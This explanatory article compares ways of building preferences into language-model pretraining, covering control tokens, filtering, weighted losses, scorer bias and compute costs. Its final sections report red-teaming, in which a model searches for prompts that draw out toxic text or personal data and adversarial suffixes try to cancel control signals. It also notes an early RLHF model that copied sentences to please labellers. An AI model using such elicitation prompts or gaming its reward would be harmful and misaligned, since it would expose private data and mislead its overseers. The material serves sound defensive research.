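# Building human preferences into language-model pretraining: control tokens, filtering and weighted losses compared

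## How preferences can enter pretraining

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict how likely each token (a word or word fragment) is to come next in a huge body of text. Most of that text comes from the internet and includes insults, home addresses, false claims and sloppy code, so the model learns to produce these too. Developers usually correct this afterwards with further training. Pretraining with human preferences instead addresses it during pretraining, using a program to score the text for how well it fits what people want and using the scores to shape what the model learns.

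"Human preferences" has a narrow meaning in this field. In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) uses the phrase to mean the preferences of the people who design the system, and sets aside the question of whose preferences ought to count. In practice, the person who chooses the scoring program determines which preferences the model is trained to follow.

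### The stages of training

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The smaller models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open-source family, were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens covering web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and many languages.

Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, usually with a falling learning rate (progressively smaller updates to the network) and a selected mix of data. People use the term loosely. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe it as several phases that refine the data, adapt the optimisation schedule and extend the length of text a model can take in. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it more broadly as any phase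 between pretraining and what follows, typically with less data than pretraining and more than the later stage.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. It uses supervised fine-tuning (more next-token prediction, on examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (the model tries answers, which are scored and used to adjust it). Developers have traditionally dealt with preferences at this stage, which is short. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts alignment and control in the final 1% of training tokens.

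### What maximum likelihood training copies

Some notation will serve for everything that follows. A document $x$ is a sequence of segments, $x = (x^1, \dots, x^{|x|})$. A segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code, and is in turn a sequence of $N_i$ tokens, $x^i = (x^i_1, \dots, x^i_{N_i})$. The model has adjustable weights $\theta$ and gives a probability $\pi_\theta$ to each possible next token, given all the text before it. Maximum likelihood training, the standard form of pretraining, adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity as large as possible, summed over all documents:

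$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid x^{<i},\, x^i_{<j}\right)$$

Here $x^{<i}$ stands for the earlier segments and $x^i_{<j}$ for the earlier tokens of the current one. The notation follows *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). Programmers usually flip the sign and minimise the result, which is called a loss. A token the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula weights every token equally, whether or not anybody would want the model to write it.

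The effect of this on bad text follows from a short calculation. Suppose a context $c$ occurs $n$ times in the corpus, and token $a$ comes next in $n_a$ of those places. Together they contribute $\sum_a n_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ to the total. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the maximum lies where the derivative $n_a / \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ has the same value for every token, and that gives

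$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c) = \frac{n_a}{n}.$$

The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. If an insult follows a certain phrase in 30 places out of 100, the best prediction gives the insult a probability of 30%, and a prediction of 0% would make the loss infinite. The probability of a longer passage is the product of such probabilities, so a perfectly fitted model that draws each token at its predicted probability would produce every kind of passage exactly as often as the corpus contains it.

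Real models only approximate this. Most contexts longer than a few words occur only once, so the network has to generalise from similar ones, and developers often sample in ways that favour likelier tokens. Still, the measurements mostly agree with the direction the calculation predicts.

Code provides the closest example of a model reproducing flaws at the rate they occur in its training data. *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025) reports fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder on 4.4 million Python functions, 4.98% of which had at least one quality issue. Of the 551,000 functions the model then generated, 5.85% had an issue. Fine-tuning on a cleaned version of the set lowered the rate significantly without hurting functional correctness. The test used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, but both use the same kind of loss. For security flaws, *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review,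 counts ten papers that associate vulnerable training examples with weaknesses in generated code.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied offensive language by training one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they used as a source of almost purely toxic text. The models' output became more toxic as the 4chan share increased, up to a share of 20%. At 10%, the average toxicity score (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on one set of prompts and from 31.2 to 46.1 on another. Many of those prompts were toxic or meant to elicit toxicity, so the scores show the direction of the effect but are weak evidence that toxicity rises in proportion to the 4chan share.

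How much a model memorises private data depends on how often the data appears relative to the size of the corpus, and on the size of the model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies and other marked texts into a corpus, some once and others up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. In an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, sixteen copies of a biography were enough for an attacker who already knew most of its details to infer the rest with close to 100% accuracy. The larger of the two model sizes they tested memorised texts after fewer copies.

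One result does not fit the frequency account well. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) took pairs of buggy and corrected lines of Java and checked which version the training data contained. It contained neither in 67% of pairs, and where it contained only one, that was more often the fix. Yet the models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix. This gap was markedly wider when the training data contained the bug, but only slightly narrower when it contained the fix. "In proportion to frequency" is therefore a good first approximation, but the safest reading is that exposure to text makes a model more likely to produce it, by an amount that varies with the material.

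### Learning first, unlearning later

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked out an early version of the usual remedy, on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, an OpenAI model of that year. People looked at four continuations of the same text and picked the best one. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give each continuation $y$ a score $r(y)$. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model $\pi$ to raise, on average,

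$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. (The prompt, on which every term depends, is left out for brevity.) Without the penalty, the model would drift into incoherent text that happens to score well. On tasks of style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for people to prefer the adjusted model's text to the original's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less smoothly. After 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the recipe came to be known, became the dominant way of aligning language models, now typically with a choice between two answers.

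The mathematics of this objective shows how much it leans on pretraining. Korbak derives the best possible solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\left(r(y)/\beta\right),$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The pretrained probability stays in the formula as a factor. Take a passage with probability 2% under $\pi_0$ and a reward $3\beta$ below that of everything else: it ends up at about 0.1%. A larger gap in reward would push it lower, but no finite gap brings it to zero, which leaves something for an adversary to look for.

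Korbak and colleagues argue that training a model to behave well from the outset is more effective than letting it learn bad behaviour and then trying to remove it. They cite earlier evidence that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and that this resistance increases with size. In their experiments, models trained with feedback from the start misbehaved less than models that received it only for the last half or the last tenth of training. Li and colleagues cite related findings that alignment training bypasses the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it, and that later fine-tuning can unintentionally reactivate that mechanism.

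Models do forget, though. In some runs, Wei and colleagues inserted their marked texts into only one stretch of training. A one-billion-parameter model that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, after 75 billion further tokens without a new exposure. Toxic web text appears throughout an ordinary pretraining run, and a brief post-training stage gives the model far less opportunity to forget it. If anything, the timing makes forgetting less likely, since texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorised better than texts spread over the whole run.

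A harder objection is that deleting bad text, the obvious way to ensure a model never acquires a behaviour, may make that behaviour harder to suppress later. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues applied the same corrections to their clean model and to one trained with 10% toxic data. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, reduced toxicity on the first set of prompts to only 38.9 in the clean model, compared with 27.5 in the other. Their explanation is that a network that has seen plenty of toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress. The models were small, toxicity was the only trait tested, and without correction the model with toxic data was plainly worse. But the result shows a difference between knowing what an insult is and being disposed to write one, which is missing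 from the slogan about unlearning.

Korbak and colleagues similarly want to impose preferences during pretraining but keep the offending text in the corpus, because removing it reduces capability and can make a model less robust. They object to training the model to imitate that text by default.

### Three ways to use a score

These methods all score each segment of text $x^i$ with a reward function $R$. The score $R(x^i)$ is higher for text that fits the preference better. $R$ may use a classifier that estimates how toxic a sentence is, or a rule checker that counts style errors in a line of code. Many methods also need a threshold $t$ and treat segments that score below $t$ as bad.

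Pretraining can use $R$ in three ways. The first is to place a marker of the score next to the text, so that the model learns what good and bad text look like and can later generate with the good marker in place. The second is to drop text that scores badly. The third is to change how much each segment counts in the loss, which can include giving bad segments a negative influence.

These methods all existed before they were used to build preferences into pretraining. Ficler and Goldberg conditioned a text generator on explicit attributes in 2017, and in 2019 Keskar and colleagues scaled the idea up in CTRL, whose control codes came from structure already in the data, such as a page's web address or the forum a post appeared on. In 2020 Welleck and colleagues published unlikelihood training, a loss that lowers the probability of chosen tokens. The weighting methods come from offline reinforcement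 learning, the study of how to learn a good policy, mostly for robots, from a fixed record of good and bad behaviour labelled with rewards. Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in 2007, and Peng and colleagues followed with advantage-weighted regression in 2019. Conditioning was also developed in this field. The decision transformer of 2021 is trained on sequences labelled with their rewards, then conditioned on a high reward when it is used. Learning from a scored text corpus is nearly the same problem as learning from such a record. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues made that connection and were the first to compare these methods, together with filtering, as objectives for pretraining a language model.

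A small invented example makes the differences easy to compute. Suppose the reward function scores 5% of the segments in a corpus as toxic. One insult occurs in 2% of all segments, and the reward function scores 90% of those segments as toxic. The corpus then divides as follows.

| Share of all segments | Scored toxic | Not scored toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the insult | 1.8% | 0.2% | 2% |
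| Does not contain it | 3.2% | 94.8% | 98% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

The 0.2% might be lines from a novel, a linguist's discussion of the word, or classifier errors. The 3.2% is other kinds of toxic text. Maximum likelihood training does not use the columns, so a perfectly fitted model, sampled without adjustment, produces the insult in 2% of its segments.

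## Scoring the training text

In practice, developers must first fill in the columns that the invented corpus above already had, and this is too much work for people. A corpus of 500 billion tokens holds roughly 20 billion sentences at 25 tokens each, and a reader who spent five seconds on each sentence would need more than 3,000 years. Developers therefore use a program, the reward model $R$, to score the text, and the language model can learn only as much about the preference as those scores express.

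### The scorers of 2023

Korbak and colleagues picked three preferences that existing software could already check.

| Scorer | Preference | Unit | Score $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | No offensive language | Sentence | Minus the probability that the text is toxic |
| Scrubadub | No personal data | Sentence | Minus the number of items found per character |
| pycodestyle | Tidy Python code | Line | Minus the number of style violations per character |

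Zero is the best possible score in each case.

Detoxify is a neural network with 124 million parameters. Its developers trained it on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that might drive someone out of a discussion. Because those comments are short, Korbak and colleagues split their documents into sentences before scoring them.

Scrubadub uses fixed patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers, login details and similar data. It also runs a small language-processing model that picks out the names of people, places and organisations, so it counts names even when they reveal nothing private. For example, "Marie Curie worked in Paris." names a person and a place, so it should count as two items in 28 characters, a score of about −0.07. By this measure, most encyclopedia articles contain a lot of personal data.

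pycodestyle checks code against PEP 8, the style guide for Python. One violation in a line of 40 characters gives a score of −0.025. The program looks only at form and never runs the code, so a tidy function that returns wrong answers gets a perfect score. Korbak and colleagues scored each line separately, although whether a line breaks the rules can depend on the lines before it.

### A graded safety score

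Two years later, in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a scorer for harm in general and used it to prepare the training data for a model called SafeLM. It rates text from 0 (safe for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, violent threats, instructions for illegal acts). Mild profanity scores 1, a minor personal insult 2, a stereotype about a social group 3, and slurs or encouragement of self-harm 4.

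They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply this scale to a sample of web pages, then trained a classifier to reproduce its scores. The abstract reports 10,000 labelled examples, but an appendix lists a training mix of about 39,000 texts: 30,000 web pages, plus 9,000 texts from 4chan and two collections of toxic writing.

The finished scorer combines two models. The trained classifier is a text-embedding model with 137 million parameters. Qwen 2.5 is a general language model with seven billion parameters, and it receives the scale as written instructions. Each text gets the higher of the two scores, which catches all the harmful text that either model flags but also includes both models' false alarms.

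Maini and colleagues tested the scorer on web pages they had held back, treating GPT-4o-mini's scores as correct. Recall in the table below is the share of texts at or above a given level that the scorer also placed at or above it. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of texts given a label for which the label is correct. F1 here is averaged over the six levels, and a perfect scorer would reach 1.

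| Scorer | F1, six levels | Recall, level 1 and up | Recall, level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | n/a | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | n/a | 10% | 26% |
| Embedding classifier (137M) | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 with instructions (7B) | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The combined scorer is far better than the older tools at detecting text that is not entirely safe. It is poor at assigning the exact level, and it misses a quarter of the texts that GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or above. High recall is also easy to achieve with a strict scorer, since flagging every text would give 100%. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that their combination gives too high a score to many texts that should score 0, which they accepted in order to keep as much harmful text as possible out of the safe part of the corpus.

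Some of the models they tried and rejected gave stranger scores. A smaller version of Qwen gave a 3 to a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". Llama 3.1 gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and exposure to radiation, which in this case was sunlight.

### How far this is human preference

None of these scorers learned from people choosing the best of several texts by a language model, as the reward model of Ziegler and colleagues did. Detoxify comes closest, because people labeled its training data, but they were judging comments written by other people. Scrubadub and pycodestyle apply rules that their programmers wrote. The SafeLM scorer was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's ratings on a scale that a group of researchers drew up, and its accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, not with people. The scale itself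 contains many debatable preferences. For example, a brief, indirect mention of someone's religious beliefs is enough for a score of 2.

Asking people would not settle the matter either. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American Language, all with some training in linguistics, rated web texts. They agreed well on whether a text contained features of the dialect, with a kappa of 0.75 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell to 0.19 on whether a language model ought to generate such a text, and to −0.02, no better than chance, on whether the text portrayed speakers in a stereotyped or harmful way. Ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a 2022 study found that people who score higher on a scale of racist beliefs are less likely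 to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

If "human preferences" means the preferences of the system's designers, as in Korbak's thesis, these scorers capture them to the extent that the designers want what the programs measure, but few designers want a model that never names a city. Korbak and colleagues used the same three programs to judge their finished models. Their misalignment score, the average badness of a model's samples according to the reward model, therefore measures how well a model learned what the scorer rewards and cannot reveal a mistake in the scorer.

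### Unit, scale and threshold

A label can apply to a token, a segment or a whole document. Document labels are the simplest to produce and store, but a long forum thread then gets a single label even if its contents are mixed. Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens worked substantially better on segments than on whole documents. Researchers have also used token labels for filtering. Scoring shorter pieces of text on their own leaves out context that may be needed to judge them. "He deserved it", for example, could refer to a prize or a beating. Castillo and colleagues, who labelled segments of 128 tokens, report that shorter ones would have needed more memory and training time.

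Scorers can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a document's label usually has to combine several scores. Maini and colleagues cut documents into chunks and kept the highest score. This catches a single harmful paragraph, but it also makes longer harmless documents more likely to be mislabeled. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, a harmless document of 50 chunks has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of being labeled harmful. Korbak and colleagues averaged the sentence scores when they filtered documents. Averaging reduces the effect of scoring errors, but it can also hide real harm. For example, if one sentence in a 100-sentence document has a toxicity probability of 0.9 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.009.

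Whether 0.009 is low depends on the threshold, which Korbak and colleagues set at 0.00078 for filtering. They list this as a positive number, but their reward never rises above zero, so it makes sense only as a toxicity probability. At that threshold, one clearly toxic sentence excludes any document of up to about 1,150 sentences. For control tokens, the cutoff was 0.00056 per sentence. A toxicity probability of 0.06% is no reason to call a sentence abusive, so "bad" here means something like "not among the cleanest text". For personal data and code style, the cutoff for control tokens was zero, so a single detected name or misplaced space made a segment bad.

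Korbak and colleagues chose these cutoffs by trial and error, comparing candidate settings by how much undesirable text the resulting models produced and how closely their predictions matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model used as a reference for general ability. This is practical with a model of 124 million parameters, but developers of large models mostly have to pick a threshold in advance. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, applied the SafeLM classifier to about 500 million documents and treated every document at level 3 or above as harmful. This marked 27.6 billion of 500 billion tokens, or 5.5%.

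A graded score gives developers more options than a good-or-bad label. They can move the threshold later without rescoring the text, treat a 2 differently from a 5, or use the score as a weight in the loss. But graded scores are harder to assign accurately. An F1 of 0.36 over six levels means the difference between a 2 and a 3 is often noise, and any method that relies on the exact score learns from that noise.

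### When the scorer is wrong

If the scorer misses an insult, the insult stays among the good text, and a model trained by any of these methods learns it as acceptable writing. The effect of wrongly flagging harmless text depends on the method. Filtering removes the text from training. Marking it as bad lets the model learn from it, but also teaches the model to avoid writing that way when it generates with the good marker. A penalty in the loss directly pushes the model away from the text.

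A scorer's false alarms can easily outnumber its correct flags, because most text is harmless. Suppose 5% of segments are toxic, and a scorer catches 75% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It then flags 3.75% of all segments correctly and 4.75% wrongly, so more than half of the flagged segments are harmless.

Those errors tend to fall on particular groups of people, so the loss is not just some good data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found a bias in the same direction with five Twitter datasets. Another team found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated a significant number of prominent American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more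 toxic than those of white nationalists.

Identity words cause a related problem. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020) explains that Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, tended to give higher scores to comments containing words such as "gay" or "woman" because these words often appeared in abuse in its training data. Korbak and colleagues used a version of Detoxify trained on a later Jigsaw dataset meant to address this. That should help with identity words, but it may not help with dialect.

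Such a bias matters more when the threshold is strict. For example, a dialect might make up 1% of harmless text, and a scorer might flag it twice as often as other harmless text. If a loose threshold flags 8% of the dialect and 4% of the rest, the dialect still makes up 0.96% of what remains. If a strict threshold flags 80% and 40%, its share drops to 0.34%. The ratio of flag rates, the usual measure of bias, is the same in both cases, but the strict threshold cuts the dialect's share of the model's good examples by about two thirds.

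The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, removed every page containing a word from a block list. By Deas and colleagues' document counts, the list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that an automatic detector identified as African American Language. It also changed which features of the dialect survived, making sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", much rarer. Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, and most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language.

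The 37% figure is rough, because when the raters checked documents the detector picked out, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Not every removal was a mistake, either, since Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to generate.

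*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that its toxicity classifier flagged tweets in African American English more often, and warns that filtering by such scores could make a model worse at the dialect. But when people rated the output of a model trained on filtered text, they found it less toxic, and the reduction was larger after prompts in African American English than after prompts in white-aligned English. A developer should therefore measure error rates separately for each group before labelling billions of segments, though the evidence does not show that toxicity scoring is useless to speakers of a dialect.

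### What scoring costs

A neural network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much as the processing itself. With a scorer of $N_R$ parameters reading $D_R$ tokens, and a model of $N$ parameters training on $D$ tokens, scoring therefore adds this fraction to the cost of training:

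$$\frac{2 N_R D_R}{6 N D} = \frac{N_R}{3N} \cdot \frac{D_R}{D}$$

If the model sees each token once, the second factor is 1.

| Scorer | Model in training | Added compute |
|---|---|---|
| 124M (Detoxify) | 124M | 33% |
| 124M (Detoxify) | 7B | 0.6% |
| 434M (SafeLM classifier, released version) | 3B | 5% |
| 4B | 3B | 44% |
| 7B (Qwen 2.5) | 1.7B (SafeLM) | 137% |

Korbak and colleagues say that scoring takes little compute compared with pretraining. This holds when a small classifier scores text for a large model, but not in their own toxicity experiment, where the scorer and the model were the same size. They also suggest compressing the scorer or running it at lower numerical precision. Labelling only part of the corpus saves compute too, and they cite Google's PaLM 2, whose developers put control tokens on only a fraction of the data and got good results on toxicity.

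The formula agrees well with a measured case. Castillo and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter model to label text for their three-billion-parameter one, and estimate that labelling enough text to train without repeating any would take around 50% of the pretraining compute. To reduce this, they labelled 54 billion tokens and trained on them repeatedly, up to 500 billion in total. The formula then gives about 5%, and they report 5–10%. They blame the repetition for a slight drop in the model's benchmark results.

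The formula gives too low a figure for a scorer like Qwen, in the table's last row, because Qwen has to read the scoring instructions along with each document and write out a reason with each score. pycodestyle has no neural network and needs negligible computation. Storage varies just as widely. One good-or-bad label for each of 20 billion sentences fits into 2.5 gigabytes, whereas the compressed dataset of Castillo and colleagues, with detailed labels taken from the labelling model's internal features, takes up 2.7 terabytes.

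### The cost of committing early

The larger expense is revising the preferences later. A developer who built them into pretraining has to relabel the corpus and train again from the start, while one who applied them only in post-training can repeat just that much shorter stage. Fixing a flaw discovered late, such as a scorer that marked a dialect as toxic, requires the same work. The difference is smaller at laboratories with heavy post-training, because some already use about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, as Minder and colleagues note.

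Saving the raw scores helps a little, because changing the threshold then requires a new training run but no new scoring. Castillo and colleagues say they abandoned a single good-or-bad verdict because it risked committing too early. They instead labelled each segment with hundreds of general features of its content, so that a user could decide after training which features to encourage or suppress.

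## Control tokens: training on good and bad labels

Once every segment has a score, a developer can label each one as good or bad in the training text. Korbak and colleagues call this conditional training. The labels are two control tokens, which are new vocabulary entries that never occur in ordinary text. The method adds only these tokens, removes nothing from the corpus and leaves the loss function unchanged.

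### The procedure

1. Score each segment $x^i$ with the reward function $R$.
2. Put a control token $c^i$ in front of the segment: the good token if $R(x^i) \ge t$, the bad token otherwise.
3. Train on all of the text, good and bad, with the ordinary next-token loss.
4. To generate, begin with the good token and set the probability of the bad token to zero at every step.

The objective is the maximum likelihood objective applied to the labelled text:

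$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta\left(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|}\right)$$

$$= \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta\left(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}\right) + \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i \mid c^{\le i}, x^{<i}\right) \Big]$$

The first term in the sum trains the model to predict the next label from the preceding tokens. The second trains it to write text that fits the label. Developers don't need the label predictions when they choose the label themselves, but the ordinary loss covers every token, including control tokens. With 25-token sentences, adding a control token to each makes the corpus about 4% longer.

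Labels may work better on segments than on whole documents partly because segment labels give the model practice at following a label that contradicts the preceding text. For example, a polite reply often follows an insult in the same thread, and the token changes from bad to good between them. A document label applies to the whole thread, so text labelled good only ever follows other text labelled good.

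Korbak and colleagues left the tokens off a random 1% of sentences. This brought the models' predictions slightly closer to GPT-3's and hardly affected how much undesirable text the models produced. They guess that text without control tokens is unfamiliar to a model trained only on text with them, and that including a small amount helps.

The developer also has to decide whether the model may generate more control tokens after the first segment. For toxicity and personal data, Korbak and colleagues blocked both tokens, so each sample contains only the good token at the start. For code, they blocked only the bad token. The model could then write a new good token before each line, and a script deleted these tokens afterwards. This is closer to training, where nearly every segment has its own label. When both tokens are blocked, the good token directly precedes only the first sentence and affects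 later ones only as part of the context.

A developer can also introduce the labels during fine-tuning, to a model trained without them. The two control tokens need embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each vocabulary entry inside the network. Badly chosen numbers could make the model assign control tokens a high probability everywhere. Korbak and colleagues started each token at the mean of all the existing embeddings, plus a little random noise. GPT-2 uses the same embeddings to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, so a new token at the mean gets the average of all the other tokens' scores. Its starting probability is therefore no higher than about one in 50,000, the chance of picking it at random from the vocabulary. Even so, the models became notably worse, in alignment and in general ability, for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning, about a third of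 the length of the study's shorter fine-tuning runs.

### Why conditioning works

Suppose the network fits its training data perfectly. After the good token, it then writes each segment as often as that segment occurs among good segments, $p(x \mid \text{good})$, instead of as often as it occurs in the whole corpus, $p(x)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = p(x)\,\frac{P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

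In the invented corpus, the insult occurs in 2% of segments, the scorer misses a tenth of those, and 95% of all segments count as good. The probability of the insult after the good token is therefore

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.1}{0.95} \approx 0.21\%.$$

That is nine and a half times lower than under maximum likelihood training, although the model has trained on every insult in the corpus.

The rest of the model's behaviour barely changes. The label depends only on the segment's score, so $P(\text{good} \mid x)$ is 1 for any particular good segment and 0 for any bad one. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every good segment by the same factor, $1/0.95$, and leaves their relative frequencies alone. The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here averages the logarithm of that factor over everything the conditioned model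 writes:

$$\sum_x p(x \mid \text{good}) \ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{good})}{p(x)} = -\ln P(\text{good}) = -\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

The measure is in nats, and a fair coin flip carries 0.69 nats. No distribution that excludes all bad text can be closer to the original by this measure.

Korbak treats alignment in general as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. Conditioning on the good label multiplies the pretrained model's probability of a text $x$ by $P(\text{good} \mid x)$, up to normalization. The ideal solution for reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same form, but multiplies the probability of a response $y$ by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. This factor is always positive, whereas $P(\text{good} \mid x)$ is exactly zero for text that the scorer flags.

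A real network does not reach zero, because it has to estimate these frequencies from limited data, but the effect is still large. In the toxicity experiment, Korbak and colleagues measured an average score of 0.0011 for text written after the good token, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model with standard pretraining.

### The limits of a threshold

Even a perfect network cannot get the insult below 0.21% in the invented corpus, because the remaining cases are insults that the scorer labelled as good. A stricter threshold catches more of them, but it also moves more harmless text to the bad side. The insult's probability falls by the factor $P(\text{good} \mid \text{insult})/P(\text{good})$, so a stricter threshold only helps if it removes insults faster than it removes everything else. Some invented settings show how this can stop paying off:

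| Segments labelled good | Insults labelled good | Insult after the good token | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.05 nats |
| 50% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.69 nats |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 3.00 nats |

The last step moves the model more than four times as far without any gain. The 2023 toxicity cutoff was similarly strict and gave the good token to only about the safest 5% of sentences. When a model is conditioned on that token, its output loses much of the corpus's variety, though the model has still learned from the other 95%.

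A threshold also ignores differences within the good group. A sentence that barely passes gets the same token as a flawless one, and the model imitates both in proportion to their frequency, so its average reward can at best equal that of the good text.

Korbak and colleagues point out that their method resembles a decision transformer, which chooses an action to match a requested reward. Their method uses a control token in place of the reward and a sentence in place of the action. Decision transformers are more flexible because the reward is a number, which lets the operator request a very good result instead of an acceptable one. However, the model has to learn what each value means, and it has to extrapolate when the operator requests more reward than the data contains.

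For text, finer labels worked less well than coarse ones in the only direct test among these studies. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) at NVIDIA wrote toxicity labels into the pretraining data in plain text. One version put "toxicity: 0.1" before clean passages and "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic ones, whatever their exact scores. This lowered the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 36%. When they wrote the exact score to two decimals instead, the reduction was only 7%. The test used a single small model with 357 million parameters and does not show why the exact scores worked less well. Probably each exact value has too few examples, and the second decimal of a toxicity score is mostly noise.

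### When the prompt disagrees with the label

A model in use continues text that somebody else has written, and that text also carries information about what should come next. Castillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and the forum site Reddit. A model without labels predicts the next token $w$ from the text so far, $h$, with a weighted average over the two sources:

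$$P(\text{Wikipedia} \mid h)\;\pi(w \mid h, \text{Wikipedia}) + P(\text{Reddit} \mid h)\;\pi(w \mid h, \text{Reddit})$$

The weights $P(\text{Wikipedia} \mid h)$ and $P(\text{Reddit} \mid h)$ are the probabilities the model assigns to each source, and whoever writes the prompt controls them. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can be enough to make the model write like Reddit. Developers can also use this to improve the model's output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that starting the prompt with Wikipedia's web address made even a standard model's samples less toxic, though the effect was larger in a model trained with such addresses.

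An explicit label replaces the guess, but the prompt still matters. Take a hostile thread in which 60% of the possible next segments are bad and 30% contain the insult. If the scorer misses a tenth of the insults here too, a perfectly fitted model writes one after the good token with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.4} = 7.5\%,$$

more than thirty times the figure without the thread. A real network is likely to do worse, since clean text after a long run of abuse is rare in the training data and gives it little to learn from.

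Korbak and colleagues tested this by having another language model search for prompts that bring out bad text. They put the good token before each prompt and blocked the bad one during the reply. The most effective prompt against the standard model drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the model with control tokens. For personal data, the model with control tokens had the worse result. A list of five email addresses made it produce 0.058 items of personal data per character, while the worst prompt for the standard model produced 0.036. After a list of addresses, another address is overwhelmingly likely to follow, and one token at the start of the text did not outweigh that. Averaged over all the prompts in the search, the model with control tokens was still much safer.

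Castillo and colleagues responded by taking the labels out of the text. In their three-billion-parameter model, a separate network processes the control signals, and the part that generates text can use the result but cannot change it. They then attacked the model with suffixes designed to cancel the topic or style they had set. When a language model proposed the suffixes, the control signal kept 92% of its effect. In Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size that was given the topic or style as an instruction in its prompt, the instruction kept 26% of its effect.

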